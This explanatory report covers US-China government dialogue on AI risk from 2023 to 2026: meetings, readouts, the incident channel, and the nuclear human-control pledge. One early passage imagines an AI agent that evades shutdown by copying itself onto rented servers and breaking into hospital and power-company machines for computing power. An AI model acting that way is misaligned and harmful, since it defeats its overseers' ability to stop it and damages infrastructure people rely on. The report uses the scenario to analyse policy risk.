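# US-China dialogue on AI risk, and whether official meetings build trust between rival powers

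## What do the United States and China discuss when they talk about AI risk?

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats leadership in the technology as a matter of national power. Since 2023 their leaders and officials have also discussed its dangers. The two governments held their first dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks stalled in 2025. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived them in 2026. The two presidents met three times that year and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

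The talks concern catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale. This could happen if people lose control of AI, if someone uses it for weapons or cyberattacks, or if it helps start an unintended war.

The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything, but in American government documents from late 2026 it just means AI, so the "SI Dialogue" with China is a dialogue about AI.

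### Three dangers

In their September agreement, the two governments committed to exchange views on "risks and benefits" but named no particular danger. Their speeches and interviews are more specific. Three dangers come up repeatedly, though the two sides do not give them equal weight.

Chinese leaders talk most about AI systems escaping human control. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi had used nearly the same phrase a month earlier. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, comes closer to the Chinese wording. In a 10 November speech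 reported in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". The phrase may appeal partly because it is vague enough to cover both a chatbot that obeys its operator and a missile that can't be launched without an officer's approval.

Loss of control could become a problem between states. Suppose an American company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, manage its own training. The agent has learned that interruptions lower its score. Before the engineers can shut it down, it copies itself onto rented servers in several countries, and the copies break into other machines to get more computing power, including some at Chinese hospitals and power companies. Chinese officials see an intrusion by American software and cannot tell whether it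 is an accident or an attack. The company may need days to work out what happened.

Bessent prefers to talk about the danger of misuse by criminals and terrorists. During the Beijing summit in May, he said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate choice to move the conversation from the two states' military rivalry to a threat they share. Analysts gave the example of an attack on the global financial system. A gang might steal a model that is good at finding unknown software flaws and use it to attack the systems banks use to settle payments with each other. If those systems froze for a week, banks in both Shanghai and New York would be in trouble, whichever city the gang had targeted.

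A small group could also misuse a model to get step-by-step help making a pathogen that its members lack the skill to make alone. Scholars and former officials raise this risk in unofficial meetings, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) lists AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as concerns the two countries share. American officials preparing for the September talks seem to have been thinking mainly of cyberattacks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that they planned to bring up AI-directed attacks and the misuse of agents.

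The "shared threat" framing has limits, however, because Washington sees part of the misuse problem as coming from China. In the same interview in which he praised the Shenzhen summit, Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and argued that an American lead was the best defence against them.

The remaining topics are military accidents and misread intentions. Bessent said in his November speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". After Shenzhen, he reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But an American and a Chinese naval drone could collide near Taiwan at night. Software on a Chinese destroyer might classify the collision as an attack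 and recommend switching on the fire-control radar. Software on an American ship might then classify the radar signal as preparation for a strike and recommend firing first. Each captain would have perhaps two minutes to decide, and neither would know how the other side's software reaches its conclusions. The ships might still fire even though humans made every decision, so a rule about human involvement removes only part of the danger.

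### Who speaks for each side

The president and White House staff decide the US position. The State Department normally handles talks with foreign governments, and in Geneva in 2024 officials from State and the National Security Council met with China's foreign ministry. The Treasury took over the lead in 2026.

Fudan University's account gives several reasons for that. Bessent already ran the economic negotiations with China, and the trade teams on both sides had begun discussing AI before the May summit. David Sacks, who had been the White House's coordinator for AI policy, moved to an advisory role in March. The Treasury also had to deal with new models that had become very good at finding weaknesses in software. By May, it was working with the eleven largest American banks to patch their software, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful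 Models* reports.

China's foreign ministry announces and explains policy, and on 19 May it confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. China's negotiators are Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads its economic and trade talks with the United States, and Li Chenggang, who negotiates trade for the commerce ministry. The two men met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in Manhattan on 20 September. At the meeting, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the discussion.

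It matters which ministry leads. When He and Bessent meet, AI shares the agenda with tariffs. At the September summit, the two sides endorsed both the incident channel and a reciprocal tariff reduction covering $30 billion of goods. This arrangement has advantages, because the trade teams meet often, have their presidents' attention, and could start discussing AI without first building a new institution. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now halt the AI talks too, and a negotiator who wants something on trade may be tempted to treat safety as a concession to exchange for it.

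Another difficulty is that neither Bessent nor He commands any troops. If their talks produce a promise about weapons, the Pentagon and China's Central Military Commission have to turn it into orders, and neither body attended the Manhattan talks. Military contacts are handled separately. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh on its numbered list of results from September. A separate paragraph below the list reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

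The choice of ministry probably also shapes what each side asks for. Wang Yi wants the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has ruled out almost exactly that. He wrote in a post after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Diplomats would have to argue about this, but the two economic negotiators have so far been able to set it aside and work on a phone line.

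### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

Diplomats classify meetings by who attends. Official talks, or Track 1, bring together serving government representatives who speak for their states. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials join them in a private capacity. People at a Track 2 meeting can float an idea and watch the other side's reaction without conceding anything. They can also keep meeting when governments stop, but their agreements don't bind their governments. R. David Edelman, whom Brookings interviewed in Geneva in the summer of 2026, has spent seven years in one Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, so it began about five years before the first official meeting.

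After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, and the two may differ. The readouts from September 2026 nearly match. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints both. The White House announced an "SI Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November", and the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list of results does not include this agreement, and Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. The name itself matters little, but the difference is a small reason to compare both readouts before accepting one side's account of what the two agreed.

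The two governments' accounts of a meeting sometimes differ more widely. After the May summit, the White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

Omissions from a readout are harder to interpret. The Chinese readout of the Manhattan talks, which appears in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has a single sentence on AI, saying that the teams discussed it. It doesn't mention Bessent's proposal for incident alerts. Five days later the incident channel was on China's official list of results, so the omission didn't mean that Beijing was uninterested. A readout with little detail can mean that the two sides disagree,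 or only that someone is saving the news for the president.

The incident channel is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons or technology. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication, not a treaty. Governments can agree on these measures fairly quickly because they give up so little. Both countries can therefore honour the arrangement and still build whatever AI systems they like.

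### Five tests of a lasting commitment

Whether these discussions amount to more than talk depends on what counts as a lasting commitment. Here, the term means a promise that both sides have stated publicly, that survives a change of leader or a crisis, and that leads to action outsiders can observe. Five tests make this definition usable.

1. Both governments publish the same words. If only one side reports a promise, the other can later deny having made it. Translation excuses small differences in wording, but it doesn't excuse a difference over who has to do what.
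2. The promise survives a change of leader or a crisis. The Geneva dialogue did badly here. After Trump returned to office in early 2025, its planned second round never reached the agenda, as Fudan University recounts.
3. A body meets again to carry the promise out. Without officials assigned to it, a summit promise can lapse and nobody has failed at their job.
4. The promise enters domestic law or doctrine. Officers follow military directives and companies follow statutes and regulations. Neither group takes instructions from a readout.
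5. Each side can check that the other complies. Verification is the general name for any means of doing this. A satellite can photograph a missile silo. It cannot photograph the software that recommends a launch.

Some of these tests are harder to pass than others. Two governments can quickly publish matching statements without meaning them. Changing military doctrine takes effort and makes enemies at home, so it is stronger evidence that a government is serious. It is too early to know whether the promises Trump and Xi made in 2026 would outlast either man's time in power, because both still hold office.

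Passing all five would show that a promise lasts, but not that it makes anyone safer. Two rivals could keep a promise for decades because it forbids something neither ever wanted to do.

### The official meetings

| Date | Place | Who met |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Near San Francisco | Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Delegations to the first government dialogue on AI |
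| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi, around the APEC summit |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi, on Trump's state visit |
| 20–21 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and Greer with He Lifeng and Li Chenggang; working teams on the second day |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi, on Xi's state visit |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi, at the APEC summit |
| Mid-December 2026 (expected) | Miami | Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit |

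## What have their official talks produced since 2023?

American and Chinese officials have held two sessions since 2023 that either government calls a dialogue on AI. The first lasted a day in Geneva in May 2024, and the second was part of a trade negotiation in New York in September 2026. The presidents raised AI more often than their officials did, and almost everything the two countries have agreed about it came from presidential meetings, usually as a sentence or two in a much longer list.

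### Woodside and Geneva

The talks grew out of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. Afterwards the White House announced that the two leaders wanted government talks to address the risks of advanced AI, and Beijing listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. Neither government gave a date or an agenda.

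AI was a side issue that day. Yukon Huang wrote in a Carnegie Endowment (2023) assessment that month that the White House saw its main successes as China's agreement to curb the trade in fentanyl ingredients and the two countries' agreement to resume military talks. China had broken off some of those talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments committed to less on AI, where they promised only to meet.

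Both governments had earlier work on AI policy to build on. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* points out that the Obama White House published a report on AI in 2016 and China's State Council published a national plan in 2017. Even so, the meeting took six months to arrange.

The American delegation at the talks on 14 May 2024 included Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology for the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from science, industry and internet agencies. American officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no joint statement and wouldn't negotiate over US controls on technology exports.

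Both governments then published separate readouts that described a constructive exchange but also included complaints. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. The complaints barely overlapped, since the American one was about how people use AI and the Chinese one was about who may buy the chips to build it. The delegations announced no agreement and no date for a second meeting.

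### Why no second round followed

The dialogue had stalled before Trump returned to office, so the change of president does not explain why it stalled. Eight months of Biden's term remained after the Geneva meeting, and the two governments used that time for other business. In Lima in November 2024, for example, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) connect the stall to the make-up of the delegations, and they want each country to pair senior officials with technical experts. The list of people in Geneva gives their account some support. A diplomat who runs relations with North America can object to chip controls with authority, but he probably can't explain how a Chinese laboratory tests a model for dangerous behaviour. If his American counterpart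 has come to ask about that, neither will learn much.

Better delegations would not have resolved the disagreement over what to discuss. Beijing's main grievance was the export controls, and Washington had ruled out discussing them before the meeting. A second meeting on the same terms would have given Chinese officials little more than another chance to protest.

China's talks with Britain make the second explanation look stronger. On 20 May 2025, a year after Geneva, the two countries held an AI dialogue in Beijing. Sun Xiaobo, the arms-control director at China's Foreign Ministry, chaired it, and officials came from China's planning commission, science and industry ministries and internet regulator. The Chinese government could still assemble a delegation for talks on AI, so the obstacle seems to have been its relationship with Washington more than a shortage of people to send.

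No official US-China dialogue on AI appears to have taken place in 2025. The best evidence is indirect. In 2026, American reporters described prospective talks as the first of Trump's second term, both in May (Mitchell, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*, 2026) and in July (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

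The two presidents did meet in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, but they had a trade war to settle. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States would cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by ten percentage points. China would lift sanctions on shipping companies and end its investigations of American chip companies.

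Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. A Track 2 group on the digital economy finished its dialogue on the day Trump and Xi met. Chinese and American participants agreed in a consensus document that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" and that high-level negotiation could lower tensions over tariffs, rare earths and market access (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). The document did not bind either government, but the idea that trade negotiators might restart official talks turned out to be a good guess.

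### The Beijing summit and the long summer

In early May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official discussions about AI. Trump arrived in Beijing the following week. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the world's "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2026).

China made the formal announcement of 19 May alone. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, made it in answer to a question, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published its own account of the summit two days earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that Washington had still not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in television interviews. Those interviews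 were then the only American record of a promise.

Nobody had settled what the talks would cover, either. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP that the agenda might be broader than in 2024. He suggested that the two sides could compare ways of managing AI's effects on society, such as on jobs for young people. His colleague Xiao Qian raised a graver concern. In comments translated by the newsletter AI Safety in China, she warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A dialogue could cover both subjects, but it would need different people for each.

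That practical problem worried analysts in the United States as well. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, argued that mistrust was only one obstacle to the dialogue. Neither government had an institution that combined the technical skill to evaluate models with authority over national security, so the people who understood the systems worked separately from those who could make commitments about them.

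MacCarthy and Schonander, who had similar concerns, advised the two governments in July to exchange technical best practices without negotiating anything. They wanted to keep export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models out of the discussion. This would avoid a repeat of the quarrel over chips in Geneva, but China would be attending talks that excluded the subject it cares about most. Asia Times quoted a Chinese commentator, identified as Chen, who made that complaint the same month. He also predicted that American policy towards China would harden after the midterm elections.

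Reuters reported in July that the governments were planning AI talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. They had not yet set dates. The meeting took place four months after the promise in Beijing, while Biden's officials had needed six months.

### New York: which first dialogue?

The New York talks of 20 September were the eighth round of economic and trade consultations between the two countries. Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong called the AI part of the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) used the same qualification in its subheading.

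The qualification matters because the Geneva talks took place 28 months earlier. The ministry claimed only that New York was the first AI dialogue held by the trade negotiators, which is true. But calling it the first also restarted the count of dialogues, in a new forum and under a different ministry. As far as is publicly known, the officials in New York took over no unfinished agenda from Geneva and no promise they could be accused of neglecting.

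The commerce ministry also said that it would stay in close contact with the Americans on follow-up work under the same mechanism. On 28 September Guo said for the foreign ministry that China would keep up exchanges "through inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear which ministry would convene the next session, and neither could easily end up taking responsibility for the dialogue.

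At the New York session, Bessent pressed for an alert channel, and both presidents had endorsed one by the end of the week. The Geneva talks had produced nothing comparable, even though the American delegation there was more specialised. The upcoming summit probably helped Bessent. Governments need results to announce at a state visit, and negotiators can agree on a communications channel in a few days because they can leave its details for later.

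### The September texts, word by word

The prospects for talks on AI risk looked poor in the weeks before Xi's visit. Several heads of American AI companies had called for tighter regulation of advanced AI. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called the companies' warnings fearmongering designed to help the United States.

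On 24 September Xi told Trump that the two sides could "continue AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits" and guard together against misuse. The phrase about risks and benefits then appeared in both governments' published texts, so officials had probably agreed on it before the presidents met. The word "continue" also fits the view that the dialogue had started in New York.

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday, 25 September. Beijing released its own list the next day, which Xinhua published in English. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording. The American and Chinese texts each have three sentences on AI.

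| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment of" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" |
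| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Side by side, the texts look like one draft with a few deliberate changes. That is an improvement on May, when only Beijing made an announcement. The first test of a lasting commitment is whether both governments publish the same words. The promise to hold a dialogue passes that test, or comes close enough that neither government could deny having made it.

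The two versions differ slightly. In Washington's, the dialogue already exists, while in Beijing's the two sides agree that it should, though this may only reflect a translator's choice. The dates differ more clearly, with "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. "By November" could mean during the month, but many English speakers would take it to mean before November begins. On that reading, a meeting in mid-October would have kept only the American promise, and one on 19 November only the Chinese promise.

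In its first bulletin on the agreement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), Xinhua announced a "next round" in November, which suggests a meeting of two delegations with an agenda. The official list, published a few hours later, had "exchange" instead. Both sides used that word, and it may matter more than the words they changed, because an exchange can be almost anything, including a conversation between the two presidents over lunch.

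Both texts also omit who will lead the dialogue, how often it will meet, and whether anyone from a military or an AI laboratory will take part. Neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that nobody had said what kind of event would justify using the channel. Neither text limits what either country may build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

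CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the resulting working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Liu had made a related argument in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* about the trade and investment boards that Trump and Xi created in May. She wrote that either government can delay or quietly revise a purchase of aircraft or soybeans, but a standing mechanism lets the two sides bargain repeatedly.

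The argument should apply to AI if the mechanism holds. The Board of Trade has a defined subject, goods that neither country considers sensitive. By September it had a working group on farm trade, while the AI dialogue had only a name and a scheduled month.

### From AI to SI

The name caused more comment than anything else in the agreement. Trump had been pushing for "super intelligence" because, he said, "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He used the term in his address to the United Nations in September, as Stan reported. The fact sheet on Xi's visit then used it for the agreement with China, four days before Trump signed the order making it the standard term at home.

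Beijing never adopted the new name, but Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, made something of a compromise in its account of the Shenzhen meeting in November. It quoted Trump calling for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", but used its own term everywhere else, including in Xi's remarks on the security risks of AI.

The arrangement works because everyone involved knows that the two terms refer to the same thing, but it could cause trouble for someone who doesn't. For example, a duty officer might join the American end of the incident channel in 2029, under a president who has gone back to saying AI. If she found a document about "SI incidents", she might assume from her computer science training that it covered only machines that surpass human beings. If an ordinary AI agent then broke into a Chinese port's computers, she might well conclude that the incident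 was somebody else's job, though reading Beijing's text would correct her mistake.

### Did a November round take place?

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. ChinaTechNews reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the most specific description an American official had given of the dialogue's content.

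The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and it also covered farm purchases, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. An exchange on testing methods of the kind Bessent described would have needed a separate session with specialists who test models. Neither government appears to have published a readout of such a session.

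If the negotiators had held a formal round on AI, it's hard to see why they would have kept quiet about it. Both governments had publicly promised an exchange by then, and China's commerce ministry publicised other meetings that month. On the day of the summit, it announced that the Board of Trade, which involved the same negotiators, had met for the first time, by video, on 13 November. Still, the silence doesn't prove that nobody met, since the Chinese readout from New York had also left out the alert proposal, which was real.

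A simpler explanation is that the presidents' own conversation was the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the September text that way from the beginning, taking "the next exchange" to mean the expected meeting in Shenzhen. If that is right, the two governments kept the literal terms of their promise but did not show that the dialogue could meet on its own, which is the third test of a lasting commitment. As of early December, there is no public sign that the dialogue has done so.

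The presidents spoke only briefly about AI in Shenzhen. Xi repeated his call for human control. According to the Chinese account, Trump only named AI in a list, after energy. Bessent later reported an agreement on military decisions, but it is not in Xinhua's readout.

The meeting bears on Chen's prediction because it took place about two weeks after the midterms, in which Trump's party lost control of Congress. Trump no longer had an election to win, yet he went to Shenzhen and asked for more cooperation. Chen wasn't entirely wrong, though, because the American restrictions on advanced chips that he complained about were still in place and were the subject of a new dispute.

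The dialogue will face a harder test when one of the two presidents leaves office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Bessent also described relations between the two countries as a relationship between two men, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He meant this as praise, but it is a little worrying for anyone hoping that the dialogue will last, because the Geneva talks also began with a personal understanding between two presidents.

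A nearer deadline is 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the two countries expires. The only known AI session since Geneva took place as part of the trade consultations.

### One phrase, two meanings

Since May, both governments have said they want a relationship of "strategic stability". The phrase comes from the Cold War, when arms-control experts used it for a situation in which neither nuclear power could gain by striking first. Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that they meant different things by the phrase.

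She writes that in Washington the phrase usually suggests reducing risk between rivals. The White House used it to introduce a list of practical results, such as aircraft orders and beef exports. Beijing gave it a much larger political meaning. Wang Yi said strategic stability required the two countries to keep their competition within "proper limits" and respect China's "core interests". He said it also rested on the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, in which the two governments set out their positions on Taiwan. The American fact sheet from May did not mention Taiwan.

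The words around the phrase have kept changing. In May, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gave the basis of the relationship as "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", so Washington had accepted the addition of "respect", a word that matters a good deal to Beijing. In November Bessent told his New York audience that the presidents wanted "a constructive relationship on the basis of balance and reciprocity", leaving out respect, fairness and strategic stability. Nine days later Xi repeated the full September formula in Shenzhen.

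The dispute over adjectives matters to AI policy mainly because China has tied the two together. On 28 September, Guo called the AI dialogue "integral to the vision" of a relationship of strategic stability. American officials tend to discuss the dialogue as a practical arrangement for managing a dangerous technology, while Guo presented it as part of a political package that includes Taiwan.

If Washington approved a large sale of missiles to Taiwan next spring, a US Treasury official would see no reason for it to affect talks about testing AI models. His counterpart in Beijing could reply that the United States had failed to respect a core interest and had damaged the relationship that the talks were part of. China suspended military talks on similar grounds in 2022, and restoring them took more than a year and a presidential summit.

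Liu calls this vagueness "a mutually useful ambiguity", and without it there might have been no shared text in September that included the AI dialogue. It let Trump present the result as a set of deals and Xi present it as a set of principles without either contradicting the other in public. The ambiguity becomes a problem only in a crisis, when each side finds out what the other thought it had agreed to.

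According to the Chinese readout from Shenzhen, the two sides will map out an action plan for strategic stability. If the plan mentions AI, Beijing will have a written version of the connection that Guo drew in September. American officials who want the AI talks to survive a quarrel over Taiwan therefore have a good reason to keep AI out of the plan.

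## Has the promise to keep humans in control of weapons lasted?

The two countries made their most specific promise about AI before the 2026 dialogue. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden has since left office, so it is already possible to see whether the promise has lasted without one of the leaders who made it.

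### A rule Washington already had

The American rule dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US policy on nuclear weapons. In it, the Biden administration declared that all critical decisions about using them must involve a human. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024). Members of Congress from both parties also introduced a bill to prevent AI from initiating a nuclear launch. A law would bind later presidents more tightly than a posture review, which any of them can rewrite.

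On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, State Department official Paul Dean said Washington would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China made the pledge six months later.

Beijing hesitated over a joint pledge, even though no government has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. According to The Diplomat, Washington had already committed itself in public, so a joint pledge would have looked like China accepting an American position and getting nothing in return.

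An arms-control white paper that China's Foreign Ministry posted in November 2025 suggests another reason. It denounces the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks, and argues that the nuclear powers' forces and policies differ too much for any one risk-reduction measure to suit them all. China wants the other nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as it has done and the United States has not. Someone who holds that view would probably see an American request for a pledge about AI as a way of avoiding the main subject.

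### What the two presidents affirmed in Lima

Both governments' accounts use the same central words to report that the two leaders affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. One Chinese version uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

The accounts differ in what surrounds those words. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders also agree to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese readout, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI and a phrase about addressing the risks of AI systems. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included both a day later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024),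 under the heading of "common understandings".

Neither government's version of the nuclear sentence mentions AI. Readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) stated the connection explicitly, reporting that the presidents wanted human control, "instead of AI", over nuclear use.

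Little is known about how the two sides negotiated the sentence. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took questions after the meeting, and the White House published the transcript as *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). A reporter pointed out that China had refused a few months earlier to sign a document from a conference in Seoul that, as the reporter described it, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Asked whether Beijing had changed its mind, Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making. When asked another question about the negotiation, he said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

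The American position had not changed. Three weeks before Lima, Biden had issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and his administration repeated its view that a human should remain "in the loop" for nuclear decisions (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). China's position had changed, and the timing of the meeting is a plausible reason. Biden had two months left in office, and Beijing wanted a smooth handover to Trump. According to the Foreign Ministry's overview, Xi expressed readiness to work with Biden "and his successor". Agreeing to a sentence on nuclear weapons let the meeting end with a result and required China to concede very little.

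Sullivan did not claim that either side had given up much to reach the agreement. He told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He argued that the statement was valuable because two nuclear powers had agreed on a basic principle and could build on it to reduce nuclear risk more generally. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would implement the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

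### After Biden left

Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments do not appear to have jointly repeated the Lima sentence. That November, a year after Lima, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to extend the agreement to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it, all of which remained to be done.

The clearest evidence of where each government stood in 2025 comes from the United Nations. Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to missile crews. That resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the Lima affirmation and urges other states to make similar ones. It also demands human control over the command systems themselves, a much broader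 requirement than human control over the final decision.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it and China abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

The United States does not seem to have retreated from its 2022 promise of human control over nuclear use, although it voted in committee against a resolution that praised the promise. In France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered on 31 October, the three governments objected that the resolution paid too little attention to the benefits of AI. They then repeated their commitment to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions"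 on nuclear use. The United States thus publicly reaffirmed the 2022 policy nine months into Trump's second term. The same statement complained about an unnamed nuclear power's "significant and opaque build-up", which clearly meant China's.

A second vote helps to explain the first. The United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. United Nations records show that only four other states voted against the resolution and five abstained, and China was in neither group. The Trump administration apparently objected to the UN as a place to make rules about AI, and Kratsios repeated that objection in 2026.

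That is a reasonable but incomplete defence of the American vote on the nuclear resolution. The resolution also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines that put human control into practice, and to tell others voluntarily how they were doing it. Those steps would have helped outsiders judge whether the Lima promise had any effect, but neither Washington nor Beijing supported them. RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate complained that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in the search for agreement, and that the nuclear powers had refused their support anyway.

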